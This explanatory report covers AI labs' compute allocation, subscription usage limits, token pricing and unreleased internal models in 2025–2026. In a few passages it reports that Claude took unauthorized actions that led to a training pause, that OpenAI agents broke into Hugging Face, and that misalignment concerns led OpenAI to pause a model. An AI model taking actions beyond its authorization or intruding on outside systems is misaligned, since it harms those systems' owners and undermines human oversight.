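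Waiting lists and closed sign-ups limit the number of customers rather than how much each one uses. In April 2026 GitHub, whose coding assistant Copilot runs on several labs' models, stopped accepting new individual subscribers, tightened usage limits and restricted Claude Opus 4.7 to a $39 plan. Willison (2026), in *Changes to GitHub Copilot Individual plans*, quotes GitHub's explanation that long sessions with several agents working in parallel used far more resources than its plans allowed for. Staged releases can have the same effect as a waiting list. Google offered its personal agent Gemini Spark first to chosen testers and then to American subscribers on its Ultra plans, though a company may stage a release to find faults as much as to save chips.

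Developers who can wait up to a day for an answer can usually send their requests as a batch, at about half the price. The lab processes batches when chips would otherwise be idle. Those are also the best times to run short experiments, so batch customers compete with researchers for the same chips.

Other customers pay extra for speed. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has a fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly for double the price, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). Faster answers take more chip time each because a rack produces more in total when more people share it. In the first section's simplified formula for Kimi K2.6, a rack with 1,738 users finishes everyone's answers in 2.6 seconds, and a rack with 348 users takes 1.04 seconds. The emptier rack is 2.5 times as fast but completes only half as many answers per second,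 so the lab has to charge double per answer to earn the same from it. These user numbers are illustrative, chosen to match Anthropic's speed and price, and a different starting point would give a different ratio.

### From flat fees to payment by use

Subscribers who pay a flat fee have no reason to save tokens until they reach a cap, while customers who pay per use have to decide whether each job is worth its price.

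OpenAI combines usage limits and prices for Codex and for Sora, its video app. *Beyond rate limits* (Cohen, 2026) explains that the company's software first checks how much of a user's allowance remains. Once the allowance runs out, the software allows a request only if the user has enough prepaid credits. It deducts the credits a moment later so that every charge leaves a record, and it refunds the user if the delay takes the balance below zero. Cohen, who works at OpenAI, writes that if the company had simply raised the limits, it would have run out of capacity to serve everyone.

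Agents made flat fees harder to sustain. Some subscribers connected their plans to OpenClaw, Peter Steinberger's agent software, and used tokens worth more than the $20 or $200 they paid each month, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT Pro $100 tier with 5X usage limits for Codex*. On April 4, 2026, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their plan's allowance with such tools, and anyone who kept using them had to pay separately (The Next Web, 2026). In May it gave subscribers a monthly credit for outside tools, separate from their main allowance. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) described the dispute as a sign that "all-you-can-eat" subscriptions might not survive agents.

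On April 2, OpenAI began selling business customers Codex seats with no usage limits and no fixed fee, charging for every token instead. In an update to *Codex now offers pay-as-you-go pricing for teams* (2026), OpenAI announced that it would stop offering new seats of this kind on its Business plans from June 24, but gave no reason.

Subscriptions now work more like prepaid compute. Google replaced daily prompt caps with limits that depend on a prompt's complexity, the features in use and the length of the chat. OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits* describes a single allowance for both products from December 2026, measured in tokens, though quick chats don't count toward it. Anthropic's subscription prices rise in proportion to the weekly allowance. Its *Plans & pricing* lists Pro at $20 a month, Max at $100 with five times Pro's allowance, and Ultra at $200 with ten times.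 Pro subscribers have to buy credits to use Fable, the company's most capable widely available model, while Max and Ultra subscribers can spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it.

### Limits from mid-2025 to December 2026

The table lists the main changes for subscribers. The two entries on Anthropic's spring 2026 restrictions come partly from news coverage, and subscribers reported Google's December change. The rest come from company notices, or from press reports and posts quoting them.

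| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2025 | Added weekly caps (August 28) | Had usage limits on Codex and Sora | Had daily prompt limits |
| January–April 2026 | Doubled off-peak allowances (March 13–28); lowered peak-hour allowances; barred outside agents from plan allowances (April 4) | Doubled paid Codex limits for two months (February 2); added a $100 plan (April 9) | Kept daily prompt limits |
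| May–June 2026 | Doubled five-hour limits and ended peak-hour cuts (May 6); raised weekly Claude Code limits by 50% (May 13) | Let users save limit resets for later (June) | Introduced compute-based five-hour and weekly limits (May 17) |
| July–September 2026 | Set weekly Claude Code limits 25% above the old standard (September 14) | Suspended the five-hour limit and reset allowances often (July) | Extended compute-based limits to Gemini Notebook (August) |
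| October–December 2026 | Dropped the five-hour cap for verified Ultra accounts (October) | Combined ChatGPT and Codex allowances (December) | Limited free users to Flash-Lite (October 9); reportedly cut Ultra allowances by 40% (December 1) |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on February 2 that the company was doubling its usage limits. He said this was to celebrate the launch of the Codex app, according to CIOL's *OpenAI raises Codex limits as AI agents move into daily development*. Axios presented the doubling as a reply to Anthropic's peak-hour caps, but those caps came weeks later.

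OpenAI's offers on April 9 look more like a reply, since they came five days after Anthropic acted against outside agents. Thurrott's *OpenAI launches $100/month ChatGPT Pro plan for heavy Codex users* reported a $100 plan with five times the Codex use of the $20 plan. OpenAI doubled that allowance until May 31, according to its *Codex Pricing*. It also extended the doubled limits on its $200 plan to the same date, according to The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI introduces a new $100/month Pro tier*. Most press coverage treated the new plan as a direct response to Anthropic.

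In *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, Anthropic credited its recent compute deals for the May 6 increases in usage limits. It said the new SpaceX deal would bring more than 220,000 GPUs within a month and directly improve capacity for Pro and Max subscribers.

A week later, Anthropic temporarily raised the weekly limits for its coding agent by 50% (*Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion*), then extended the offer. When the promotion ended in September, the company called the new limits a permanent 25% increase. The developer Reece (2026), who quoted the announcement, had to read it several times before he understood that it was bad news. An allowance of 100 before the promotion had risen to 150 during it and then fell to 125, 25% more than the original but 17% less than subscribers had been getting.

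OpenAI was generous with Codex usage limits in the summer, often resetting them so that subscribers who had used up their weekly allowance got a full new one. Codex Resets, a website that logs announcements by an OpenAI employee, counted 35 resets by July, an average of one every 8.9 days. Several marked Codex and a related work product passing 7, 8 and 9 million active users. Subscribers could also save resets for later. The Decoder's *OpenAI kicks off the AI price wars* linked this option to competition with Anthropic and reported that OpenAI was also considering lower token prices.

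Google's new limits in May annoyed subscribers who reached them sooner than expected, and the company was adjusting them within about a week, according to Thurrott's *Google tweaks Gemini's new usage limits after listening to feedback*. When it introduced the limits, Google also cut the price of its top Ultra plan from $250 to $200 and added a $100 version. In August it applied the same kind of limit to its research tool, as Shin (2026) announced in *We're introducing flexible usage limits for Gemini Notebook*.

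The cut in December is less certain. *Google AI Ultra users cry foul over 40% cut to usage limits* (McNeal, 2026) reports that one subscriber measured the $200 plan's weekly allowance at about 2,200 units before December 1 and nearly 1,300 afterwards. Google had also removed two models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Argon, which left subscribers with models that use up the allowance faster. Its introductory discount on Gemini 4 Carbon had just ended as well. Some subscribers said that Google's safety checks counted against their limits.

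### The price of a token and the price of a task

Anthropic released three versions of Fable in 2026, and each made agents cheaper to run. Anthropic's *Claude Fable* lists Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens in June. It also lists a much lower price for cached input, which is text the model has already processed and whose intermediate results the company has kept, so the chips can skip most of the prefill work. In September, Fable 5.1 kept both main prices but cut the price of cached input by three-quarters, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1, cuts cached token pricing by 75%*. *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026) lists a further 20% cut to all three prices in November.

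The effect on an agent is larger than the main prices suggest. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps to finish a job, and at each step it rereads 75,000 cached tokens, reads 1,000 new ones and writes 800. The last column shows the job's cost, excluding the charge for storing text in the cache.

| Model | Input | Output | Cached input | Illustrative job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (June) | $10 | $50 | $1.00 | $12.50 |
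| Fable 5.1 (September) | $10 | $50 | $0.25 | $6.88 |
| Fable 5.2 (November) | $8 | $40 | $0.20 | $5.50 |

Between June and November, the main prices fell by 20%, while the cost of this job fell by 56%. Moving from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 cut the job's cost by 45%, the most that Anthropic said customers would save. A job with little repeated text would not have become cheaper in September.

The comparison also assumes that every model needs the same number of tokens. A model with a lower price per token can cost more per job if it reasons for longer, starts more helper agents or needs more attempts. Fable cost twice as much per token as Anthropic's Opus model in September, but Aleinikov (2026) argued in *Claude Fable and Mythos Pricing* that Fable could be cheaper for agents because it had the lowest price for cached text of any Claude model.

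*Two Meters* (paddo, 2026), a developer's account of ten days of Claude Code use, notes that the September price cut for Fable 5.1 applied only to customers paying by the token. Subscribers got no discount, and some on the Max plan reported that the model used up their five-hour allowance in 15 to 20 minutes.

A lab can cut prices without giving customers more chips. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 generates text up to 30% faster than its predecessor. If better software alone accounted for the speedup, each token would need up to 23% less chip time, about the same as the price cut. But Anthropic could also have gained speed by putting fewer users on each rack, which would make each token cost more to produce.

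### A heavy user on a $200 plan

A programmer on Anthropic's Ultra plan who runs one agent for eight hours on each of 22 workdays would use about 1.5 billion tokens a month at the rate of Steinberger's agents, which used 8.4 million an hour. With the same mix of tokens as in the job above, a million tokens cost about 72 cents on Fable 5.2, so the month's use would cost $1,060 at list price, more than five times the subscription fee. Anthropic states the plan's allowances only as multiples of Pro's, so it is unclear whether the programmer would reach a limit before using that many tokens.

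The tokens' list price differs from what they cost Anthropic to produce. At the illustrative rate of 10 million tokens per chip-hour and $2 per chip-hour, the programmer's tokens cost $296, so the company loses about $100. If a chip handles twice as many tokens per hour, the company makes about $50. An agent running day and night would cost the company $1,210 at the lower rate of 10 million tokens per chip-hour. Outsiders don't know the true rate, so they can't tell how much use makes a subscriber unprofitable.

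Light users make up for heavy ones. If nine other Ultra subscribers each cost $100 to serve, the ten together pay $2,000 and cost about $1,200. Light users no longer cover the difference when too many subscribers run agents all day, or when one uses an extraordinary amount. Anthropic said that one user "consumed tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan" (quoted in Willison, 2025). If that means at least $20,000 at list price, the usage was worth at least 100 times the fee.

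Subscriptions can remain far cheaper than the API even after their usage limits are cut. If each of the units in McNeal's article is worth a dollar at list price, Google's $200 plan allowed about $9,500 of use a month in November and $5,600 in December. The December figure is still 28 times the fee. Anthropic's Max and Ultra plans include monthly API credits equal to the subscription price. Anthropic can afford that only if serving tokens costs it much less than it charges, or if many subscribers leave their credits unused.

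### Why a lab might tighten a limit

A usage limit applies to one customer at a time, but the compute split depends on the total:

chip-hours for customers = users × tokens per user × chip-hours per token

If Google's subscribers each used 40% less and their number grew by 67%, they would occupy as many chips as before. If Claude Code customers each used 17% less, in line with the cut in their limits, 20% more customers would offset the reduction. Actual use also falls by less than the limit, since many customers never reach it. Customers' share of chips can therefore rise, fall or stay the same when limits are tightened.

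Each possible cause should leave different evidence.

| Cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| More research use | Research chip-hours grow faster than the fleet while customers' chip-hours stall or fall |
| A surge in demand | Customers use more chip-hours in total although each has a lower limit |
| Late chips | The fleet is smaller than planned, and limits rise soon after delivery |
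| A costlier model | Limits tighten mainly for that model, which needs more chip time per token |
| Abuse | The change affects few accounts, and verified customers keep their allowances |
| A wish for profit | Revenue per chip-hour rises, and the company rents fewer chips or sells the freed capacity |

Supply and demand largely explain why Anthropic cut peak-hour usage limits in spring 2026. The company's revenue more than doubled between the first quarter and the second, while its spending on compute rose by 64%. It ended the cuts as soon as it had contracted for more chips, apparently before most of those from SpaceX had arrived.

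That explanation leaves out Anthropic's choice to keep chips in research. If the estimate that Downing reported is right, research had most of the company's compute in those months, so Anthropic could have relieved its subscribers earlier by taking chips from researchers. By the marginal-value rule, it should have done so only if those chips were worth more with customers. Its choice contributed to the shortage for customers, even if research gained no chips when the limits fell.

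Some limits have a narrower cause. Anthropic's rules for Fable on its cheaper plans and GitHub's for Opus 4.7 are consistent with the cost of running large models. The weekly caps of 2025 are consistent with an effort to curb abuse and extreme use, because Anthropic expected them to affect few people and described the behaviour it wanted to stop. In October, the company lifted the five-hour cap only for verified Ultra accounts, which would make sense if it was worried about shared and resold accounts. But Anthropic wrote the notices that support both explanations, and a company would rather blame abuse than admit that it had sold more than it could deliver.

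Profit is harder to separate from research. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that OpenAI took in about $6 billion and spent $4 billion on inference in the four months when GPT-5 was its main model. Cutting that spending by a tenth without losing revenue would have raised its gross margin from 33% to 40%. But because labs pay fixed rent on long contracts, a tighter usage limit raises profit only if the lab can later rent fewer chips or use the freed ones to serve customers who pay more. Until then, the spare chips may well go to research.

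Competition can lead companies to raise usage limits regardless of how they divide computing power between research and customers. OpenAI raised its Codex limits while the number of users was growing quickly, so customers almost certainly used more chips, but those chips could have come from new deliveries, idle capacity or research. A change in limits therefore doesn't show whether research gained or lost computing power.

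Google's reported cut in December is the hardest of the 2026 changes to explain. The loss of two cheaper models suggests that serving costs or pricing played a part. Google may also have shifted capacity to research, since its policy gives DeepMind's research first claim. To settle the question, Google would have to publish total chip-hours for its customers and for DeepMind before and after December 1. User and token counts for each model would help, but they wouldn't show where any freed chips went.

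### Chips that moved between customers and research

SpaceX is the clearest example of a company moving computing power from its own work to customers. It sidelined some of its own projects while renting chips to Anthropic and Google. But these customers also develop AI, so they may be using some of the chips for their own research.

Pichai said that DeepMind's priority can limit Google's cloud sales, which is direct evidence that customers sometimes wait because of research. In that remark, he didn't identify any particular chips taken from customers or link DeepMind's priority to the limits on Gemini subscriptions.

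When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August 2026, it moved most of the freed chips to other research, though it could have given them to customers. Codex subscribers had weekly limits at the time, so the heaviest users could have benefited from more capacity.

Anthropic's deal for Colossus 1 is the best-documented case of a lab directing chips to subscribers, but the deal added to Anthropic's supply, so researchers didn't have to give up any chips. In its May notice, Anthropic said it expected nearly a gigawatt of new capacity from Amazon by the end of 2026, and Google and Broadcom are due to start supplying up to five more gigawatts in 2027. If Anthropic raises its limits again when that capacity becomes available, delays in supply will seem to be the main cause of the rationing. If it doesn't, outsiders will need to know how fast use has grown before they can suspect that the chips went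 to researchers.

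## Models used inside a company before or instead of release

Usage limits apply only to the models a company sells, and its staff may be using a better one. The release gap is the difference between a company's best internal model and its best public one, measured in time or in capability. If a company releases each model four months after its staff start using it, and its models improve by one point a month on some test, the public is always four points behind. If progress doubles to two points a month, the public is eight points behind, although the delay is still four months.

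Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, who said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources are anonymous and the article gives no test scores, so it is better evidence that a gap exists than of how large the gap is.

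### How scarce chips can keep a model inside

A frontier lab has millions of customers but only thousands of employees, so it may have enough chips to run a model for its staff but not to serve it widely. Suppose a lab has a million chips, with 300,000 serving customers and 20,000 running agents for its researchers, and a new model needs five times as much chip time per token. If everyone switched to it and used as many tokens as before, customers would need 1.5 million chips, more than the lab has. The researchers would need 100,000, which the lab could supply by cutting other work.

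The larger model can easily pay for itself when the lab's own researchers use it. If a researcher costs the lab $3,000 a day and the larger model costs $500 a day more to run than the old one, it only has to save the researcher 80 minutes of an eight-hour day. The $500 should include what the chips could have earned from customers, which may be well above the cost of renting them.

A lab can keep a large model for internal use and sell a smaller one trained on the large model's answers, or it can sell the same model with less computing time for each question. In both cases, outsiders can test only the version the lab releases. Their tests measure a product designed to be affordable for many people, while the lab's researchers may be using something slower and better.

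### Cases from 2025 and 2026

The 2025 cases in the table involve the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. In July OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard, and said it would not release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. A version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think model also reached gold-medal standard. On August 1 Google released a faster version, which reached only bronze level in the company's own tests. Google explained in *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025) that the gold-medal version took hours to reason through hard problems.

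The dates in the second column are the earliest known, so staff may have used some of these models for longer.

| Model | First known internal use or result | Public release | Stated reason for delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Olympiad model | July 2025 | None planned for several months | Experimental research model |
| Google's Deep Think, gold-medal version | July 2025 | Faster version on August 1, 2025 | Hours of computing per problem |
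| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026 | Partners only, from April; Fable 5, a newer model of the same class, on June 9 | Hacking ability; serving cost, in a leaked draft |
| Claude Mythos 5 | By June 9, 2026 | Vetted partners only; same model with more safeguards, as Fable 5, on June 9 | Possible misuse |
| OpenAI's Astra | By August 7, 2026 | A version was public by mid-November | Possible hacking ability; misalignment |
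| OpenAI's mathematics model | By October 6, 2026 | Unreleased on November 24 | Safety, according to staff |
| Claude model behind the 3-SAT algorithm | October 16, 2026 | No matching public model known | Unclear |
| Claude model behind the Riemann proof | November 2026 | Unreleased on November 24 | Safety, according to staff |
| Claude model behind the invariant subspace result | By December 2, 2026 | No matching public model known | Unclear |
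| Internal version of Gemini 4 | By December 2, 2026 | Gemini 4 is public, but how the internal version differs is unknown | Unclear |

Where the table cites staff, Mills's sources were describing unreleased models in general, so the reason may not apply to each one.

The most precisely documented case is 3-SAT, a logic problem that computer scientists had long expected to need exponentially growing time. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal research model found the core of a faster method on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. At the $125 per million that Anthropic charged for Mythos Preview, those tokens would cost $1,750. That excludes input tokens and any failed attempts, but many university departments could have afforded the run and, as far as anyone outside Anthropic knows, couldn't do it because they didn't have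 the model.

In the last Anthropic case, an internal model answered a decades-old question about linear operators on infinite-dimensional spaces by finding a counterexample, which the company published on December 2, according to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras. Google DeepMind published a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory the same day, produced by a team of agents using an internal version of Gemini 4, according to Radar Digital. The Google case is weaker evidence of a release gap because the internal version could be the public model with different tools or more computing time.

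### Why companies hold models back

The cost of serving Mythos delayed its release, or at least limited it. Fortune (2026) revealed the model on March 26 after a data leak, a month after Anthropic's staff had started using it. In a draft announcement quoted by The Decoder, Anthropic called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and said it was working to make it "much more efficient before any general release". Fable 5 came out in June at a price per token 60% lower than Mythos Preview's. According to Quartz, Anthropic still planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions for only two weeks and to restore it once supply caught up with demand.

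Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview to its launch partners in *Project Glasswing* and just over 40 other organizations that maintain important software. Cost alone would not explain this limit, since a company worried only about chips could have sold the model to anyone willing to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in free use. At list price, that is less than 2% of what it spent on compute in the second quarter, so serving this small group put little strain on its computing capacity.

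Possible misuse better explains the choice of partners. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card, a document about its abilities and risks, that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The company wanted defenders to have that ability first. It added that its safety policy did not require the limited release.

Anthropic later sold two configurations of one model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to their system card (Anthropic, 2026). The public gets Fable, with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology, while vetted partners get Mythos, with some of those safeguards lifted. This difference takes little computing power, but it can mislead outsiders, because a low score for Fable on a hacking test may reflect the safeguards rather than the model's ability.

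Government action delayed some access after release, and moving chips to customers would not have shortened these delays. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reported in October that the US Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and that Anthropic restored them on July 1. According to notices on the page for Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company first restored Mythos 5 to some American organizations with the government's approval, then announced the end of the controls. Lawfare also reported that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

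Unfinished training is the most ordinary reason for using a model internally before release, and the easiest to mistake for secrecy. Mythos Preview's first internal users got an early version on February 24, while training and testing continued. Fable 5 was released 105 days later, but the company could not have released the finished model on February 24. According to Heath (2026), a technology reporter, OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run was still on hold on August 21 while the company studied misalignment, so there was no finished model from that run to release.

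Companies often have several reasons for holding a model back and can choose which to emphasize. *Anthropic’s New Model, The Mythos Wolf, Glasswing and Alignment* (2026), a summary of an article by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, lists security, limited computing power, a focus on business customers, and a wish to stop Chinese developers from training on Mythos's answers. Reasons for releasing a model can also be mixed. Fortune (2026) noted that Fable 5 came out just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares, though the company had also added the safeguards it said were missing in April.

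### Anthropic's steps in November 2026

On November 30 Amodei described several new measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). News reports often treated a pause on releasing models and a delay in training one as the same thing, although the first delays customers' access to a finished model and the second postpones the model itself.

CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, which had fallen short of the standard he thought more capable models needed. He gave no end date for the pause. If researchers keep improving models in the meantime, the gap between Anthropic's internal and public models will grow.

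Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text and other data. The delay could later narrow the gap between the models used inside the company and those available to customers, if customers receive existing models while the next one is late. For now, the release pause keeps customers from catching up.

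Amodei called a six-week wait "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thought the true figure was slightly higher. His estimate is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic did not stop its other research, and its staff can run experiments and improve existing models through reinforcement learning while they wait. Lifland's figure comes from a forecasting model, and he wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does.

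A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether outsiders could tell this pause from a normal gap between training runs. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and been due to spend several weeks on later stages anyway. Another reader replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a false claim. Neither had evidence about the company's schedule. Chip records could show that pretraining stopped, but not when the next run would otherwise have started.

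The third measure limits what staff may do with a finished model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. The company calls this an experiment. The rule does not delay sales, so it shortens the head start that capabilities researchers have over customers. If Anthropic had applied it to Mythos Preview from February 24, their head start before the release of Fable 5 would have been 91 days instead of 105.

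Lifland expected this rule to have a bigger effect than the pretraining delay, because it would apply to every new model. He estimated that if Anthropic followed it throughout a period of rapid automation, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Agents could still use the new model for safety work during the 14 days, and older models could continue with capabilities research, so the wait would not necessarily free any chips for customers.

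Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model while it tested the model and strengthened its monitoring. Such a delay limits how much staff benefit from an unreleased model without improving the public one. Staff's advantage over customers in useful work can therefore shrink even when the unreleased model remains just as far ahead in capability.

### What outsiders can infer

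Public benchmarks give a lower bound on the capability of a company's best internal model, which is presumably at least as good as its best public one, but they do not show how much better it is. Outsiders can sometimes measure the gap afterwards. When Anthropic published the date of Mythos Preview's first internal use, outsiders learned which model the company had been using six weeks earlier. Such dates help establish typical delays, but these are a poor guide once a company has paused its releases.

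A lab's total compute limits how large a training run it can do in a given time. A million H100s running for 90 days at 30% of their rated 16-bit speed perform about 2.3 × 10²⁷ operations. If the lab used only a tenth of those chips for the run, the total would be 2.3 × 10²⁶, so an outsider who doesn't know how the lab divided its compute could misjudge the run's size by a factor of ten. Even with an exact figure, an outsider could not tell how good the model was, since better methods and data can produce a better model from the same number of operations.

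Hiring shows what a company is short of, but AI agents have weakened the link between staff numbers and research, so transfers between teams can be more informative. In September, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and had given pretraining researchers safeguard work. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reported that in November the company was moving more than 100 additional employees away from the teams that build its models. The transfers are consistent with Amodei's account of a real change in priorities, but also with Anthropic having been alarmed by something it saw in an internal model. Outsiders know about the transfers only because Anthropic announced them.

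Published discoveries are the best public evidence about unreleased models. On October 6, OpenAI released results from an internal model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reported that there were 372 results, that each settled or substantially advanced an open problem, and that nearly all came from one agent given one prompt. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). The published results equal about 9% of that number, which is still impressive, but someone who read only the successes would greatly overestimate the model's reliability.

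Outsiders could test whether a public model can match such a result by giving it the same problem and the same number of tokens. They would need many attempts, because if the internal model solves a problem like this once in ten tries, an equally good public model would still fail 20 times in a row about 12% of the time. They would also have to make sure the public model had not learned the answer from the published paper.

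Security discoveries are harder to interpret. An unreleased Anthropic model found an 18-year-old flaw in the firmware used by most servers, according to MadRobot's *An unreleased Anthropic AI found an 18-year-old hole in the firmware* (2026). Google found the same flaw, so the discovery doesn't show that Anthropic's model had a unique ability. Companies also have good reason to keep such findings quiet until someone fixes the software. Nolan mentions rumours in late November that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. The company had not confirmed them, and some experts thought some of the claims were exaggerated or mistaken.

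Revenue comes from released models, so it provides almost no direct evidence about unreleased ones. A company's sales might be slow because its public models have fallen behind, even if its internal models are excellent. Investors had little other evidence. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after Amodei's announcement, which could reflect confidence in its unreleased models, relief about safety, or something unrelated.

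In August Heath offered three interpretations of Anthropic's silence after OpenAI paused work on Astra: its alignment methods might be better, its internal models might be less capable, or it might have seen warning signs that it had not discussed. Anthropic told Axios, for *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Less than two weeks later, news broke that Anthropic had itself paused some training after Claude took unauthorized actions. This fits Heath's last interpretation if the company already knew about those actions in August. Outsiders could not have determined which of the three was right from Anthropic's revenue, hiring or benchmark scores.

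### Whether a larger internal share hides capability

Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, warned about internal models well before these cases. In its *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix, Matteo Pistillo and colleagues called the governance of advanced AI inside companies a "critical blind spot" and expected the most advanced systems to be deployed first inside the companies that develop them. Three months earlier, METR had argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that testing a model just before its public release is not an adequate way to manage the risks.

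On this argument, a lab that gives more chips to internal work can train larger models, run more experiments and let its agents spend longer on each problem. If those agents help to build the next model, progress inside the company speeds up. With fewer chips left for customers, the lab may release its new models later or in smaller versions. Scores on public benchmarks would then rise slowly while internal capability rose quickly, and outsiders would notice only when the company published a discovery or had an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Mills, the break-in involved unreleased models.

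Each step is plausible, but devoting a large share of compute to internal use doesn't guarantee a strong model. Z.ai and MiniMax devoted most of their compute to R&D in 2025 and were still behind the frontier. Much R&D spending goes on experiments that fail. A lab's R&D compute can also grow while its share of the total falls. If total compute grows fourfold and R&D's share drops from 60% to 40%, R&D compute still grows 2.7-fold.

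Companies also lose money by waiting. In the earlier example of a model that would raise Anthropic's sales by 20%, the company would lose about $1.1 billion for each month it waited. A competitor may also release something similar first. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) observed that Anthropic went from considering Mythos too disruptive for the public to selling a model of the same class in less than three months.

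Competition can also favour secrecy, because competitors can train on a released model's answers. A model kept internal can speed up the company's own research without helping them, and this reason is stronger the more the model contributes to that research. Mills reports a debate at both companies about keeping future frontier models internal and giving outsiders access only through products for particular fields. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

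Companies publicize their best results, at least in mathematics. Anthropic published its 3-SAT paper within 11 days of the discovery, and noted that an internal OpenAI model had reportedly reached a similar result independently. When two companies are that close, each has a strong incentive to publish first. A theorem is also good publicity and reveals little about how the company trained the model. But an improvement in training methods is worth more if competitors don't know about it, so companies are least likely to publish the discoveries that matter most for their next model.

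The dated cases support Apollo Research's view that a release gap exists. In both years companies had models with abilities that the public could not use, and in late 2026 the discoveries continued while Anthropic had paused general releases. The table cannot include a model that nobody has leaked or announced, as was true of Mythos for a month, so the cases cannot show how common complete secrecy is.

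These cases give much less support to the idea that the division of computing power causes the gap between internal and released models. Serving cost is a documented factor only for Deep Think and Mythos, and Anthropic's concern about hacking explains more of the Mythos delay. For most of the later models, the known or likely reasons are safety and unfinished work, so a lab could move half of its research chips to customers and still keep its best model internal.

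## What companies must disclose, and proposals to report and check the split

Outsiders have to estimate the compute split because companies can mostly keep it private. IFP, a Washington think tank, lists facts that would help the public follow the automation of AI research, including how much compute each company uses for training, other research and customers. IFP found that US federal and state law requires companies to make very little of this information public.

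### What the law requires in December 2026

| Rule | What companies provide | Who receives it | What it shows about the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| US securities law | Financial results, major risks and commitments | Investors and the securities regulator | Spending by purpose, with chips and salaries often combined |
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework that covers internal use, summaries of internal-use risk assessments, and incident reports | The public gets the framework; the state gets the rest | Nothing directly |
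| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework that covers internal use, and incident reports | The public gets the framework; the state gets the reports | Nothing directly |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Records on each model, including the computation used to train it | The EU's AI Office, on request | Training compute for one model at a time |
| US voluntary framework of June 2026 | Early access to top models | The US government | Nothing publicly known |

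Securities law comes closest to requiring companies to disclose the split, but a company with public shareholders doesn't have to separate the chip-hours it gives to research from those it gives to customers. The customers' share of Anthropic's compute is therefore still an estimate, even after its S-1. OpenAI has no public shareholders and doesn't have to publish accounts.

California's SB 53 covers models that only a company's staff can use. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its internal-use risk assessments, by default every three months. State officials may learn from these summaries that a company considers an internal model dangerous, but not how many chips it uses to run the model.

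According to IFP, neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires disclosure specific to automated research. Neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face break-in.

The EU collects information about compute directly, but only for individual models. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to record the computation used in training. The code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, includes a form for this. The public doesn't see the completed forms. Even if it did, most of a company's chips would remain unaccounted for, since final training runs made up only about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024.

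The US voluntary framework is about access to models. According to Lawfare, an executive order in June 2026 called for companies to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't rule out that officials also ask about compute.

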